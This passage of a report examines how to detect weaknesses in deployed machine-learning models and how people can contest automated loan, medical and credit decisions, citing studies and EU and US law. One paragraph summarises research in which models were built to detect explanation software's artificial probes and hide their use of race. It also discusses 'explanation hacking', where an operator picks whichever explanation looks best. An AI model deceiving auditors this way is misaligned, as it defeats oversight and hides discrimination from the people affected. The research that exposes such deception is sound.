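The model may do well on young applicants and on self-employed ones, but badly on people who are both. Software can search for such combinations automatically, a technique engineers call slice discovery. One approach trains a small decision tree to predict which cases the main model gets wrong, and then uses the tree's branches to define the slices. Images have no columns to combine, so the software groups images that produce similar activity inside the model. A person then looks at the groups with many errors and tries to name what their images have in common.

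Searching the test data for groups of cases where the model performs badly can reveal a weakness that no engineer thought of, such as frequent errors on pedestrians carrying umbrellas. It misses weaknesses on kinds of cases that are absent from the test data, and some of the groups it finds share no feature that a driver or clinician could recognise.

Searching more slices also produces more false alarms. Twenty yes-or-no features give 760 slices defined by two features each. If every slice held 60 cases and the model were equally good on all of them, the bank could still expect about two slices to have nine or more errors by chance. It should search one half of its data, then count the errors in the slices it flagged using the other half.

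The maximum-deviation method in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* finds the inputs on which a model and a reference model differ most, without needing known outcomes. The search can cover every input the model might receive, including a body temperature of 27°C, or women when the training data contained only men. A decision tree sorts all inputs into boxes and gives each box one output, so comparing two trees only requires comparing the outputs of boxes that overlap. If one tree has 50 boxes and the other 20, that takes at most 1,000 comparisons. A bank could compare a new model with its old scorecard in this way. A large difference may be an error or a real pattern that the old scorecard missed, so someone should look at the applicants concerned.

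### Warnings about individual cases

A reviewer assessing an application wants to know whether to doubt the model's score for it. The simplest warning uses the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its answer being right. The operator can check from past records whether these probabilities are accurate. For example, about 90 per cent of the answers given with 90 per cent confidence should turn out to be right.

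A low-confidence warning catches borderline cases but misses confident errors, which do more harm because nothing prompts the reviewer to look twice. The applicant whose file contained a namesake's defaults scored 0.8, well above the threshold, so the case would not have triggered a warning.

The other common warning is for inputs unlike the training data. The software measures how far a case lies from the nearest training cases and flags it if that distance exceeds a cut-off. This can catch a fogged camera lens or an income entered in the wrong currency. It misses cases that look ordinary but that the model has learned to handle wrongly, and it flags harmless novelties, such as a car in an unusual colour.

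Setting up such monitors is hard. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten practitioners, mostly from the car and telecommunications industries. Five had trouble defining what a monitor should measure and were especially unsure how a confidence score relates to a correct output. One engineer could not inspect the model because the supplier would not disclose the details. The same engineer said that passing detections through a second check reduced the share of real objects that the system reported. This is dangerous if the check suppresses correct detections of pedestrians. Ten interviews are too few to establish how common these problems are.

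### Whether explanations help experts notice a bad model

If the warnings fail, an expert might still notice from an explanation that the model is relying on something irrelevant. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was the cause. The first two cases came without AI. The next six came with a model's ratings, three from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians also saw explanations and 231 did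 not. The explanations were heatmaps marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, written for the researchers' university, reports that clinicians were right about 73 per cent of the time without AI. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and the heatmaps did not help clinicians recover. In some cases the heatmap highlighted areas of low bone density, which is a sign of age and irrelevant to pneumonia. To benefit, a clinician had to work out from the heatmap that the model was using age, and then conclude that it should not. With only three biased cases, clinicians also had little chance to notice a pattern, so someone who used the same model for months might do better.

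Experience gives only partial protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent, and that of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

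Some later studies of explanations are more encouraging. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9 per cent with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7 per cent when they also saw explanations, although 20 of them got worse. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a less favourable trial, in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with AI and to 88.5 per cent when heatmaps were added, but the further gain was not significant. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) discusses a pilot study with clinicians, which was reviewed by an expert group convened by the UK medicines regulator. It reports that local explanations increased both trust and diagnostic accuracy, but also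 that clinicians relied too heavily on the AI's suggestions.

These results are weak evidence that explanations help people notice a bad model. If a model is usually right, an explanation can raise people's accuracy simply by making them more likely to follow the model, and this does harm when the model is wrong.

Developers have more time and skill than a clinician on a ward, but attribution may fail them too. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues trained image models to rely on cues planted in the data, then checked whether explanations would reveal those cues to someone who did not know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes pointed to a planted cue in models that did not use it. Attribution is better suited to checking a specific suspicion than to finding an unsuspected weakness.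 Even then, a developer who suspects that a model is using age can test this more directly by changing the age and rerunning the model.

### Withdrawing the model, referring cases or telling people

Once new cases confirm that the model is bad at assessing the recently self-employed, the bank can stop using it for these applicants, have a person decide the doubtful cases, or keep using it and disclose the weakness.

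Withdrawing the model from a slice makes sense only if staff can recognise those cases before the model runs and the bank has a better way to decide them. The recently self-employed were 60 of 2,400 borrowers, so a bank with 10,000 applications a month might have about 250 to assess by hand. It should first measure how often its reviewers are wrong about the same kind of applicant. If they are wrong in 20 per cent of cases and the model in 15 per cent, withdrawing the model would lead to more wrong decisions.

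The model can also abstain case by case, passing any case below a confidence threshold to a person. This is called selective prediction, and the share of cases the model still answers is its coverage. Lower coverage usually raises average accuracy, but it can lower accuracy for some groups. Suppose the model is right about 60 of 100 people in one group and wrong about the other 40, and it has low confidence in 40 of the right answers but only 10 of the wrong ones. If it abstains on those 50, it is right about only 20 of the remaining 50, so its accuracy on this group falls from 60 to 40 per cent.

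In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found such confident errors in real data. They tested five datasets on which models were known to use misleading cues. When the task was to recognise hair colour in photographs, accuracy on the worst-served group fell as the model abstained more. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65 to 75 per cent for the worst group, but from 77 to 95 per cent for the next-worst. In another dataset, the model had to check chest X-rays for fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss the fluid in patients without one, whom doctors may not yet have diagnosed.

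Jones and colleagues also compared each model with a hypothetical one that gave as many right and wrong answers but spread its abstentions evenly across groups. The worst-performing group did worse under the real models. Abstention helped every group once the researchers trained the models to perform about equally well on all groups. That training requires data on who belongs to which group, which many operators don't have.

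Groups can also differ in how often the model abstains. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that uncertainty tends to concentrate in groups that are rare in the training data. At the bank, applicants from those groups would more often have to wait for a person to decide. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that groups have equal coverage (the share of cases the model decides) at every threshold only if the confidence score is statistically independent of group membership. Coverage may still be equal at one particular threshold, but equal coverage does not imply equal accuracy. The bank therefore has to count both abstentions and errors for each group at the threshold it uses.

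Abstention rates do not always differ much between groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict whether a pupil will answer a question correctly. When the models abstained on 20 per cent of predictions overall, the rates by gender were between 19 and 22 per cent. The rates varied more by school year, from 15 to 18 per cent in Years 5 to 8 and from 22 to 29 per cent in Years 9 to 11. The paper does not treat this as unfair, because abstention followed the difficulty of the predictions. An operator that wanted equal rates would need a separate threshold for each school year.

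*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) objects that such checks usually cover only broad groups and can miss smaller ones within them. It proposes that the model abstain only where the data contradict both possible answers. For example, if about half the people in a subgroup repay their loans, the data contradict both approving everyone in it and refusing everyone. The model would not abstain on a subgroup merely because it is small and has little data.

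These calculations all leave out the person who receives the case, and simulations of abstention typically assume that people then decide as they would have without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians, again using patients with respiratory failure. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. When the model's prediction for a disease was wrong, a randomly chosen half of the clinicians saw it, and the other half read instead that the model "defers to you". The researchers could withhold every wrong prediction because they knew the true diagnoses, and they also withheld a few correct ones to make the set-up more realistic. The table gives the results for these predictions.

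| What the clinician saw | Correct treatment decisions | Treated without need | Left untreated despite need |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The model's prediction | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A notice that the model deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong predictions stopped the excess treatment but not the missed treatment. Clinicians may have taken the notice to mean that the disease was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. Missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by only 2 among those who had. That comparison was exploratory, and the two groups also differed in age and training. A hospital that introduces abstention should still measure missed treatments afterwards, because a real system would also fail to withhold some of its wrong predictions.

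If the bank keeps using the model, it should tell the reviewer which applicants the model performs badly on, how often it was wrong about them, how many cases were tested and which version of the model was used. The reviewer can use a specific warning, such as "Wrong in 26 of 200 recently self-employed applicants, compared with 5 per cent overall", to decide which applications to check more carefully. She can't do that with "The model may be less accurate for some customers". The applicant needs the same information in plain language, because a declared weakness may give her grounds to challenge the refusal.

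Article 13 of the EU's AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to tell operators about its accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups. The provider owes this duty to the bank, not to the applicant. The duty covers only what the provider knows, so the provider's instructions would not include a weakness that the bank discovers among its own customers.

Safety standards in the English health service already require a hazard log, which lists known hazards and the measures taken against each. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes adding global attributions and bias checks to these logs. The proposal is conceptual, and its only worked example is a simulated sepsis warning system. Error rates for each slice of the data would be a more useful entry, because attribution is poor at revealing unsuspected faults.

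### Claimed and local performance of the Epic sepsis model

A provider's performance figures may be accurate for the places where it tested the model but wrong for the operator's cases. The best-documented example concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. In 2018, Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Studies usually report such a model's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, which would be 0.5 if the scores were random.

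Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, while a 2021 validation at the University of Michigan found 0.63. Results from outside validations ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, which may partly explain the differences. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a high AUROC may reflect the doctor's suspicion. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several Epic models performed worse, and less consistently, in outside studies than in the company's own reports.

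Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a different type of model that learns from each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They measured an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The old version, running silently on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84.

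This time the headline claim held up, but it was little help to a hospital deciding how to use the model. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more cases. At the 60 per cent level, 74 to 87 per cent of flagged patients did not have sepsis. Staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case due to begin within 12 hours. The model also performed worse at the two sites made up only of specialist referral hospitals, probably because sepsis that begins during a hospital stay is harder to predict. An audit by age, sex, race and ethnicity found no comparable weakness.

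Even these results may overstate the model's performance. All four health systems had tuned it on their own patients, so the results do not show how it performs without tuning. Its alerts were also live, so an alert could prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study later counted as signs of suspected infection, which would make the alert look correct. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which suggests that this effect was small.

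According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version as of August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

Epic does declare that the new version's scores are unreliable during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10 per cent of sepsis cases at Emory and 30 per cent at Michigan. An alert set to catch 60 per cent of the remaining cases at Michigan would catch about 42 per cent of all sepsis cases there. A hospital that tells its staff the first figure should also tell them the second.

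## Giving a person the grounds to contest a decision

If the bank says its model is often wrong about recently self-employed people, an applicant in that group has reason to suspect that her refusal was a mistake. She still needs evidence about her own case, and how much depends on whether she wants the bank to review its decision or change it.

### Asking for a review and asking for a reversal

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote define contestability as giving people information on which they can base a demand to revoke a decision. They distinguish two standards of evidence. The triggering standard requires the information to show a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review. The overturn standard requires it to justify reversing the decision. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to an applicant whose file contains defaults by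 someone with the same name. A birth date that doesn't match hers should be enough to start a review. To overturn the refusal, she would also have to show that the bank would have lent to her without those defaults.

Huang and Grote adopt the triggering standard for their definition. They also assume that software alone makes the decision, because a person who weighs the model's output can add or remove errors.

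Recourse, by contrast, assumes that the bank was right to refuse the applicant. Both sides can then cooperate, since the bank would like more customers who repay. In a dispute, their interests diverge. The bank may lose money and trust if it admits an error, so it has a motive to withhold the evidence the applicant needs.

"Wrong" also has two meanings here, which Freiesleben, Meding and König separate in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with her characteristics x repays, and let τ be the probability above which the bank lends. (The score now measures the chance of repayment, not the risk of default.) The bank would like to lend whenever y = 1, but it cannot observe y in advance. The best it can do with the data is to lend whenever p(x) > τ. What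 it actually does is lend whenever

p̂(x̃) > τ

where p̂ is the model's estimate of p and x̃ is the data on file. A refusal can therefore be wrong because she would have repaid, or because the bank misjudged what her characteristics warrant. The second error can come from the model, from the file or from both.

Both tests measure the bank against its own standards. These definitions do not cover an applicant's ethical complaint that the threshold is too strict, or that lenders should not consider age at all.

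### What a surprising explanation proves

Some explanations make a model look absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on data about 1,000 German loan applicants. It rejected someone who had asked for 1,344 but would have accepted the same person if the request had been for 1,382. The applicant could appeal on the ground that asking for more money should not make a loan easier to get, but the researchers argue that this ground is weak, even if the applicant's intuition is correct.

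Their first theorem concerns counterfactuals. Suppose two applicants are so similar that the bank ought to treat them alike, but the model refuses one and accepts the other. At least one of those decisions must be wrong, but the conflict between them doesn't show which.

In a small example, a single number x between 0 and 1 describes each loan applicant and is also the true probability that the applicant repays. The bank's threshold is 0.5, so it should lend to everyone above 0.5. Its model wrongly estimates the probability as 2x for applicants below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for the rest, so the bank accepts everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused, then learns that someone at 0.26 would have got 0.52 and the loan. (The paper puts the second person at 0.25, but its own rule refuses an applicant at exactly 0.25.) She is right that the bank should treat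 them alike, but it should have refused both, so the mistake her evidence exposes is the other applicant's approval.

LIME, a common explanation method, gives even weaker grounds. It runs the model on many small variations of a case and fits a straight line to the results. The slope for each input shows whether increasing that input raises or lowers the output nearby. If higher income should only help, a negative slope for income means the model's estimates must be wrong somewhere near the applicant, provided the line fits well enough that its mean squared error is smaller than the variance of the income term alone. But an estimate can be wrong without changing any decision. In the example above, an applicant at 0.60 gets a slope of −2 where the true slope is +1, and the model still rightly accepts everyone within 0.10 of her.

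The third method, Anchors, looks for a rule such that nearby cases satisfying it nearly always get the same output. On the German data, one such rule combined a low checking-account category with a loan of more than 31 months. An applicant might reply that her savings are reason enough to lend to her. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that this conflict, too, shows only that the model is wrong about some nearby case, not necessarily hers, but their argument has a gap. If a correct rule without exceptions covers the applicant and calls for a loan, then refusing her is an error. Their counterexample avoids this problem only because its rule doesn't cover the person concerned. In practice the gap matters little, because such rules are rare. Even a very high salary stops being reason enough to lend once the bank learns of large debts.

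An explanation that clashes with common sense can still justify a review. The tree that preferred the larger loan classified about 68 per cent of applicants in the test data correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct for about 70 per cent. The absurd counterfactual did come from a poor model, but it didn't establish that the refusal was wrong. Since most models make some errors, the bank could fairly ask for more evidence.

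### Equally good models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three stronger kinds of evidence. One comes from the other models the bank could easily have ended up with. Developers choose some settings by judgement or convention, and others, such as the random seed, arbitrarily. Many of the models they could have produced are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Marx, Calmon and Ustun measured it on the COMPAS data in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020). Models within 1 per cent of the best model's accuracy gave conflicting predictions for 44 per cent of the people in those data.

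Suppose the bank trains 100 equally good models, of which 35 approve the applicant and 65 refuse her. Only one of the two decisions can be what her characteristics warrant. If that is approval, 65 models are wrong about her, and if it is refusal, 35 are. Either way, at least 35 per cent are wrong. A model drawn at random from this process therefore has an estimated chance of at least 0.35 of misjudging her. In general the lower bound is

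θ = min{ P(approve), P(refuse) }

where the probabilities range over the models that the process could have produced.

The bank's model refused her, which is wrong if approval was warranted. The vote does not show whether it was, so 0.35 is not the probability that this refusal is wrong. If 65 models had approved her and 35 had refused, the bound would still be 0.35, although her argument would be much better because the bank's model would be in the minority. If all 100 had refused her, the bound would be zero, but they could still all be wrong, for instance because they learned from the same unrepresentative loans.

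The calculation also assumes that her data are correct and that the bank picked its model at random from the equally good ones. If the bank instead lets all 100 models vote and follows the majority, its decision doesn't depend on which model it picked, so the bound doesn't apply. The case is still uncertain, though, because 35 models disagreed with the majority.

The estimate has a sampling error too. With 100 models, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for the share that approve runs from about 26 to 45 per cent. With very few models, the estimate of the bound is also too low on average. If the true split is even and the bank trains only two models, they agree half the time, giving an estimate of 0, and disagree half the time, giving 0.5. The estimate therefore averages 0.25 instead of the true value of 0.5.

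A more practical difficulty is that the bank trains the models, so it could produce 100 near-copies that differ only in their random seed and report that they all agree. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want the set to be drawn at random from the plausible, high-performing models and built without using the applicant's data. The applicant can't check this herself, but an auditor could.

Some proposals count multiplicity, the disagreement among models of similar accuracy, as evidence that can warrant reversing a decision. If such models vote 65 to 35 against a loan applicant, that seems a better reason to review the decision than to reverse it. Models also disagree when a case lies close to the threshold. An applicant whose true probability of repaying is 0.49 might win many votes, although a bank with a threshold of 0.5 would be right to refuse her by its own standard. She would have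 a better case if the models' estimates ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, because the bank would then know very little about people like her. The bank should therefore report the spread of the estimates along with the vote.

### Wrong data, and facts the model never saw

The applicant has a much stronger case if her file contains errors. If she proves what the correct data are and the same model accepts her on those data, the bank must either reverse the refusal or reject its own model's decision. This argument assumes that the model decides correctly when its inputs are correct. That is a strong assumption, but it is awkward for a bank to dispute while it relies on the model for everyone else.

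To make this case, she has to see the data the bank used. She also needs what Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access, which lets her run the model on a limited set of inputs she chooses. Suppose she removes the namesake's defaults and the predicted risk falls from 0.8 to 0.45. The bank refuses loans only when the risk is above 0.6, so this is enough to overturn the refusal. If the risk falls only to 0.7, she can still insist that the bank correct her file, but not that it give her the loan.

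A decision can also be right given the recorded data but wrong given a further fact. A student accused of cheating might produce handwritten notes and a version history showing how an essay developed. A loan applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence. They support its use with a theorem that the best possible decisions based on more information contain, on average, no more errors than the best possible decisions based on less. Intuitively, this is because a decision-maker can always ignore the extra information.

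As stated, the theorem holds only for a threshold of 0.5, but the principle holds for other thresholds if one counts costs instead of errors. Suppose a bank lends only if the chance of repayment exceeds 0.9, and every applicant in some group has a chance of 0.92. It lends to all of them, and 8 per cent default. New evidence then splits the group into halves with chances of 0.89 and 0.95. The bank now refuses the first half, most of whom would have repaid, and its share of wrong decisions rises from 8 to 47 per cent. But a threshold of 0.9 implies that one default is as bad as nine lost good customers. If a lost good customer counts as 1 and a default as 9, the average cost per applicant falls from 0.72 to 0.67, so the bank is better off by its own standard.

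The bank usually has no model that accepts a new employment contract as an input, so the applicant has to negotiate with a person and persuade them that the contract raises her chance of repaying by enough. Some wrong refusals can't be corrected with any evidence. For example, an applicant might be able to repay only because she will win the lottery, which nobody can show in advance.

### Which questions to put to the model

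An applicant rarely knows at first what went wrong. Huang and Grote consider several ways a decision can fail and ask whether a counterfactual would help the applicant notice.

A counterfactual explanation can help a person contest a decision as discriminatory, if it happens to be the right one. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom an automated system screened out because of his results on a personality test. He needed the counterfactual that a better test result would have got him an interview. He also had to show that the result reflected his illness and that the illness did not affect his work, which he could support with reports from earlier jobs. A candidate without such reports could receive the same counterfactual and be unable to use it.

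A counterfactual that changes only a forbidden characteristic can be enough on its own to contest a decision. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom an employer would have hired if he had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. Software built for recourse would report the extra year. It tends to leave out characteristics people can't change at will, such as race, sex and age, but these are the most useful for proving discrimination. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race even if some measure of distance ranks it as a larger change.

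Testing one characteristic at a time isn't always enough. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were different. Each extra characteristic roughly doubles the number of combinations to test, so five characteristics with one alternative each require 31 counterfactuals.

A model can also be accurate in general and wrong about someone unusual. In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that his risk would not be high if he weren't vegan. This seems reasonable because vegan diets are often low in iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. If the model is right 95 per cent of the time, he has to argue that his case is among the 5 per cent it gets wrong. The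 counterfactual gives him a starting point, provided he knows enough medicine to see why it doesn't apply to him. His diagnosis is also overruling evidence if the model never received it.

Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find clerical errors. Huang and Grote's third applicant, Aisha, is refused a mortgage because her recorded debt-to-income ratio is too high. The figure might be outdated, or the bank might have used the wrong formula. She will notice either error only if her counterfactual happens to mention the ratio. Showing her the file is easier and more reliable, as long as it includes her debts, her income and the ratio the bank calculated.

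Because no automatic procedure can identify which counterfactual a person needs, Huang and Grote propose letting people choose a limited number themselves. The refused applicant might have five queries. She could use the first to submit her file unchanged and check that the result is still 0.8, then remove the defaults, then lower her age. She shouldn't need to use a query to find out what the file contains, since the bank can show it to her. Many people won't know which facts about themselves matter, so the proposal includes case workers who know the law, the field and earlier disputes, and therefore which questions to ask.

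The limit exists because the answers can reveal the model and personal data about other people. If a score is a weighted sum of 20 inputs, 21 well-chosen queries with exact answers are enough to calculate every weight. The bank could answer only "accept" or "refuse", which reveals less, but then the applicant would not learn how close she came.

Another objection is that people who understand a model can game it, changing how they look on paper without becoming more likely to repay. Huang and Grote add that privileged people are better placed to do this, so gaming could widen existing inequalities. The objection applies more to recourse than to contesting a past decision. An applicant gets no dishonest advantage from learning that the model responds to race, and she can't fake a correction that the credit bureau has confirmed.

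Cost is a more serious problem. Case workers are expensive, and answering each new piece of evidence takes staff time. Training 100 models is cheap for a credit score calculated from a table of figures, but could be too expensive for a large neural network. Critics also object that nobody demands this much transparency from human decision-makers. Huang and Grote leave open how much expense is acceptable, but reply that the alternatives, such as having independent institutions certify models, take away the individual's part in the process. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that an operator who can't help people contest its decisions should perhaps not automate them. Showing people their own data, however, costs very little and exposes the errors that are easiest to prove.

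In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita and colleagues gave 267 participants a loan scenario and varied whether it included an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest the outcome. Explanations improved participants' view of the information they received, and the chance to contest improved their view of the procedure. The study found no evidence that human oversight had an effect. In their comments, participants worried about information overload and wanted lenders to consider personal circumstances while treating everyone consistently. These were opinions about an imagined decision, so a bank can't use them to determine which information would help someone prove an error.

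### Explanations supplied by the other side

Explanation methods can contradict each other even when nobody is trying to deceive. For an applicant with x = 0.60, the badly trained model discussed earlier gives an estimate of 0.8, compared with an average of 0.5. LIME gives x a slope of −2, so a higher x appears to count against her. A Shapley attribution gives x a contribution of +0.3 in her favour. Both are correct, because LIME compares her with applicants whose x is close to hers, while the Shapley attribution compares her with the average applicant.

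Krishna and colleagues found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that common explanation methods often disagree about which features matter most on real datasets. The data scientists they studied had no principled way to choose between methods and relied on rules of thumb. A bank can therefore choose the method, reference group or counterfactual that makes its decision look best, without saying anything false. Huang and Grote borrow the term "explanation hacking" for this. One proposed remedy is to require the explanation that best conveys why the system decided as it did. Huang and Grote doubt that this is enough, because race might have changed the decision without being the main reason for it.

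A provider can also build a model that deceives the explanation software, as Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). LIME and SHAP both test a model on artificial variations of a case, many of which don't resemble any real person's data. The researchers built models that judged real people by a sensitive characteristic such as race, but switched to a harmless feature when the input looked artificial. The explanations then often named the harmless feature. An investigator has a better chance of exposing the deception by running the stored model on real applicants' records and changing only their race.

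### What information the law provides

In the EU, rights to such information come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 protects people against significant decisions made solely by automated means. Where the law permits such decisions, people can generally contest the outcome and obtain human review. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading interpretation of that phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

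A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the score it sent her indicated very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. When she tried to enforce the ruling, a second court appointed an expert to determine what information the agency had to give her. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. It also included other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's answer.

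The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, clear enough for her to understand which of those data the agency had used. The explanation must let people contest the decision effectively. A complex formula alone would not be enough, nor would a description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that the Austrian court could accept a counterfactual, a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the real assessment differed from the one described to her, the agency also had to explain the difference.

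The opening words of Article 15(1) give her the right to see the personal data an organisation holds about her, so she can check it. For contesting a decision, this is probably more valuable than a counterfactual, which may show only an error somewhere near her case. If she finds someone else's defaults in her file, that can lead directly to a reversal.

Dun & Bradstreet had pleaded trade secrecy. The Court held that a company relying on trade secrets or other people's privacy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. National law may not rule out access in advance whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austrian law generally did. Having the information also lets the authority compare the explanation with the actual calculation, which the applicant usually can't do.

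Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the right to an explanation should include votes among equally good models and a right to run queries. The judgment mentions neither, and they cite no ruling that extends the right that far.

The duty to explain the logic is also limited to automated decisions. According to Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, the Court held in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. A bank whose reviewer really weighs each application may fall outside the rule, but its customers can still demand to see their data.

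Article 86 of the AI Act would help them more, because it also covers decisions that people make on the basis of a high-risk system's output. The operator must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to such an explanation, and Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the article excludes systems for critical infrastructure.

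It is less clear when people can start using Article 86. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the requirements postponed to December 2027 are those in the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems are among those postponed. Until someone settles the point, an applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR where she can.

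In the United States, lenders must give refused applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, does not let a lender say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a circular on how this duty applies to complex algorithms, but has since withdrawn it. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists the circular among the affected documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* dates the announcement to 12 May 2025 and reports that the withdrawal is not necessarily final.

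The withdrawal did not change the Act or the regulation. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, a lender can't excuse noncompliance by saying that its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, points out that the withdrawal notice contains no criticism of the guidance's conclusions. The center also advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

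A US notice that gives "two recent defaults" as a reason would immediately alert the applicant to her namesake's record. Such notices are much less useful against discrimination, because lenders usually list no more than four reasons and choose the method that ranks them. A forbidden characteristic could therefore decide a close case without appearing in the notice.

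## Reviewing a contested decision and correcting it

The refused applicant has found two defaults in her credit file that belong to someone with the same name, and she asks the bank to review her case. Whether a review corrects anything depends on what the bank lets the second reviewer see and do.

### From the notice to the search for similar cases

The review starts with the notice of refusal, because the applicant will argue against the reasons the bank gave her. The Colorado Department of Law's *ADMT Chatbot Act Rulemaking* (2026), a draft of rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT), contains sample notices. In one, a tenant's deposit is $2,500 because her application "did not provide sufficient rental history". The draft also requires operators to name each source of personal data, including the original source behind a data broker, so the applicant would learn that her data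 came from the credit bureau. The reviewer needs to see the notice exactly as the bank sent it, because if it gave the wrong reason, the applicant's evidence may address something that did not affect the decision.

She also needs a practical way to reply. The Colorado draft calls for at least two methods that people can use at any hour and that a competent person monitors. The reviewer should see the applicant's original letters and documents, because a clerk's summary such as "disputes credit history" would leave out the birth date that proves her point.

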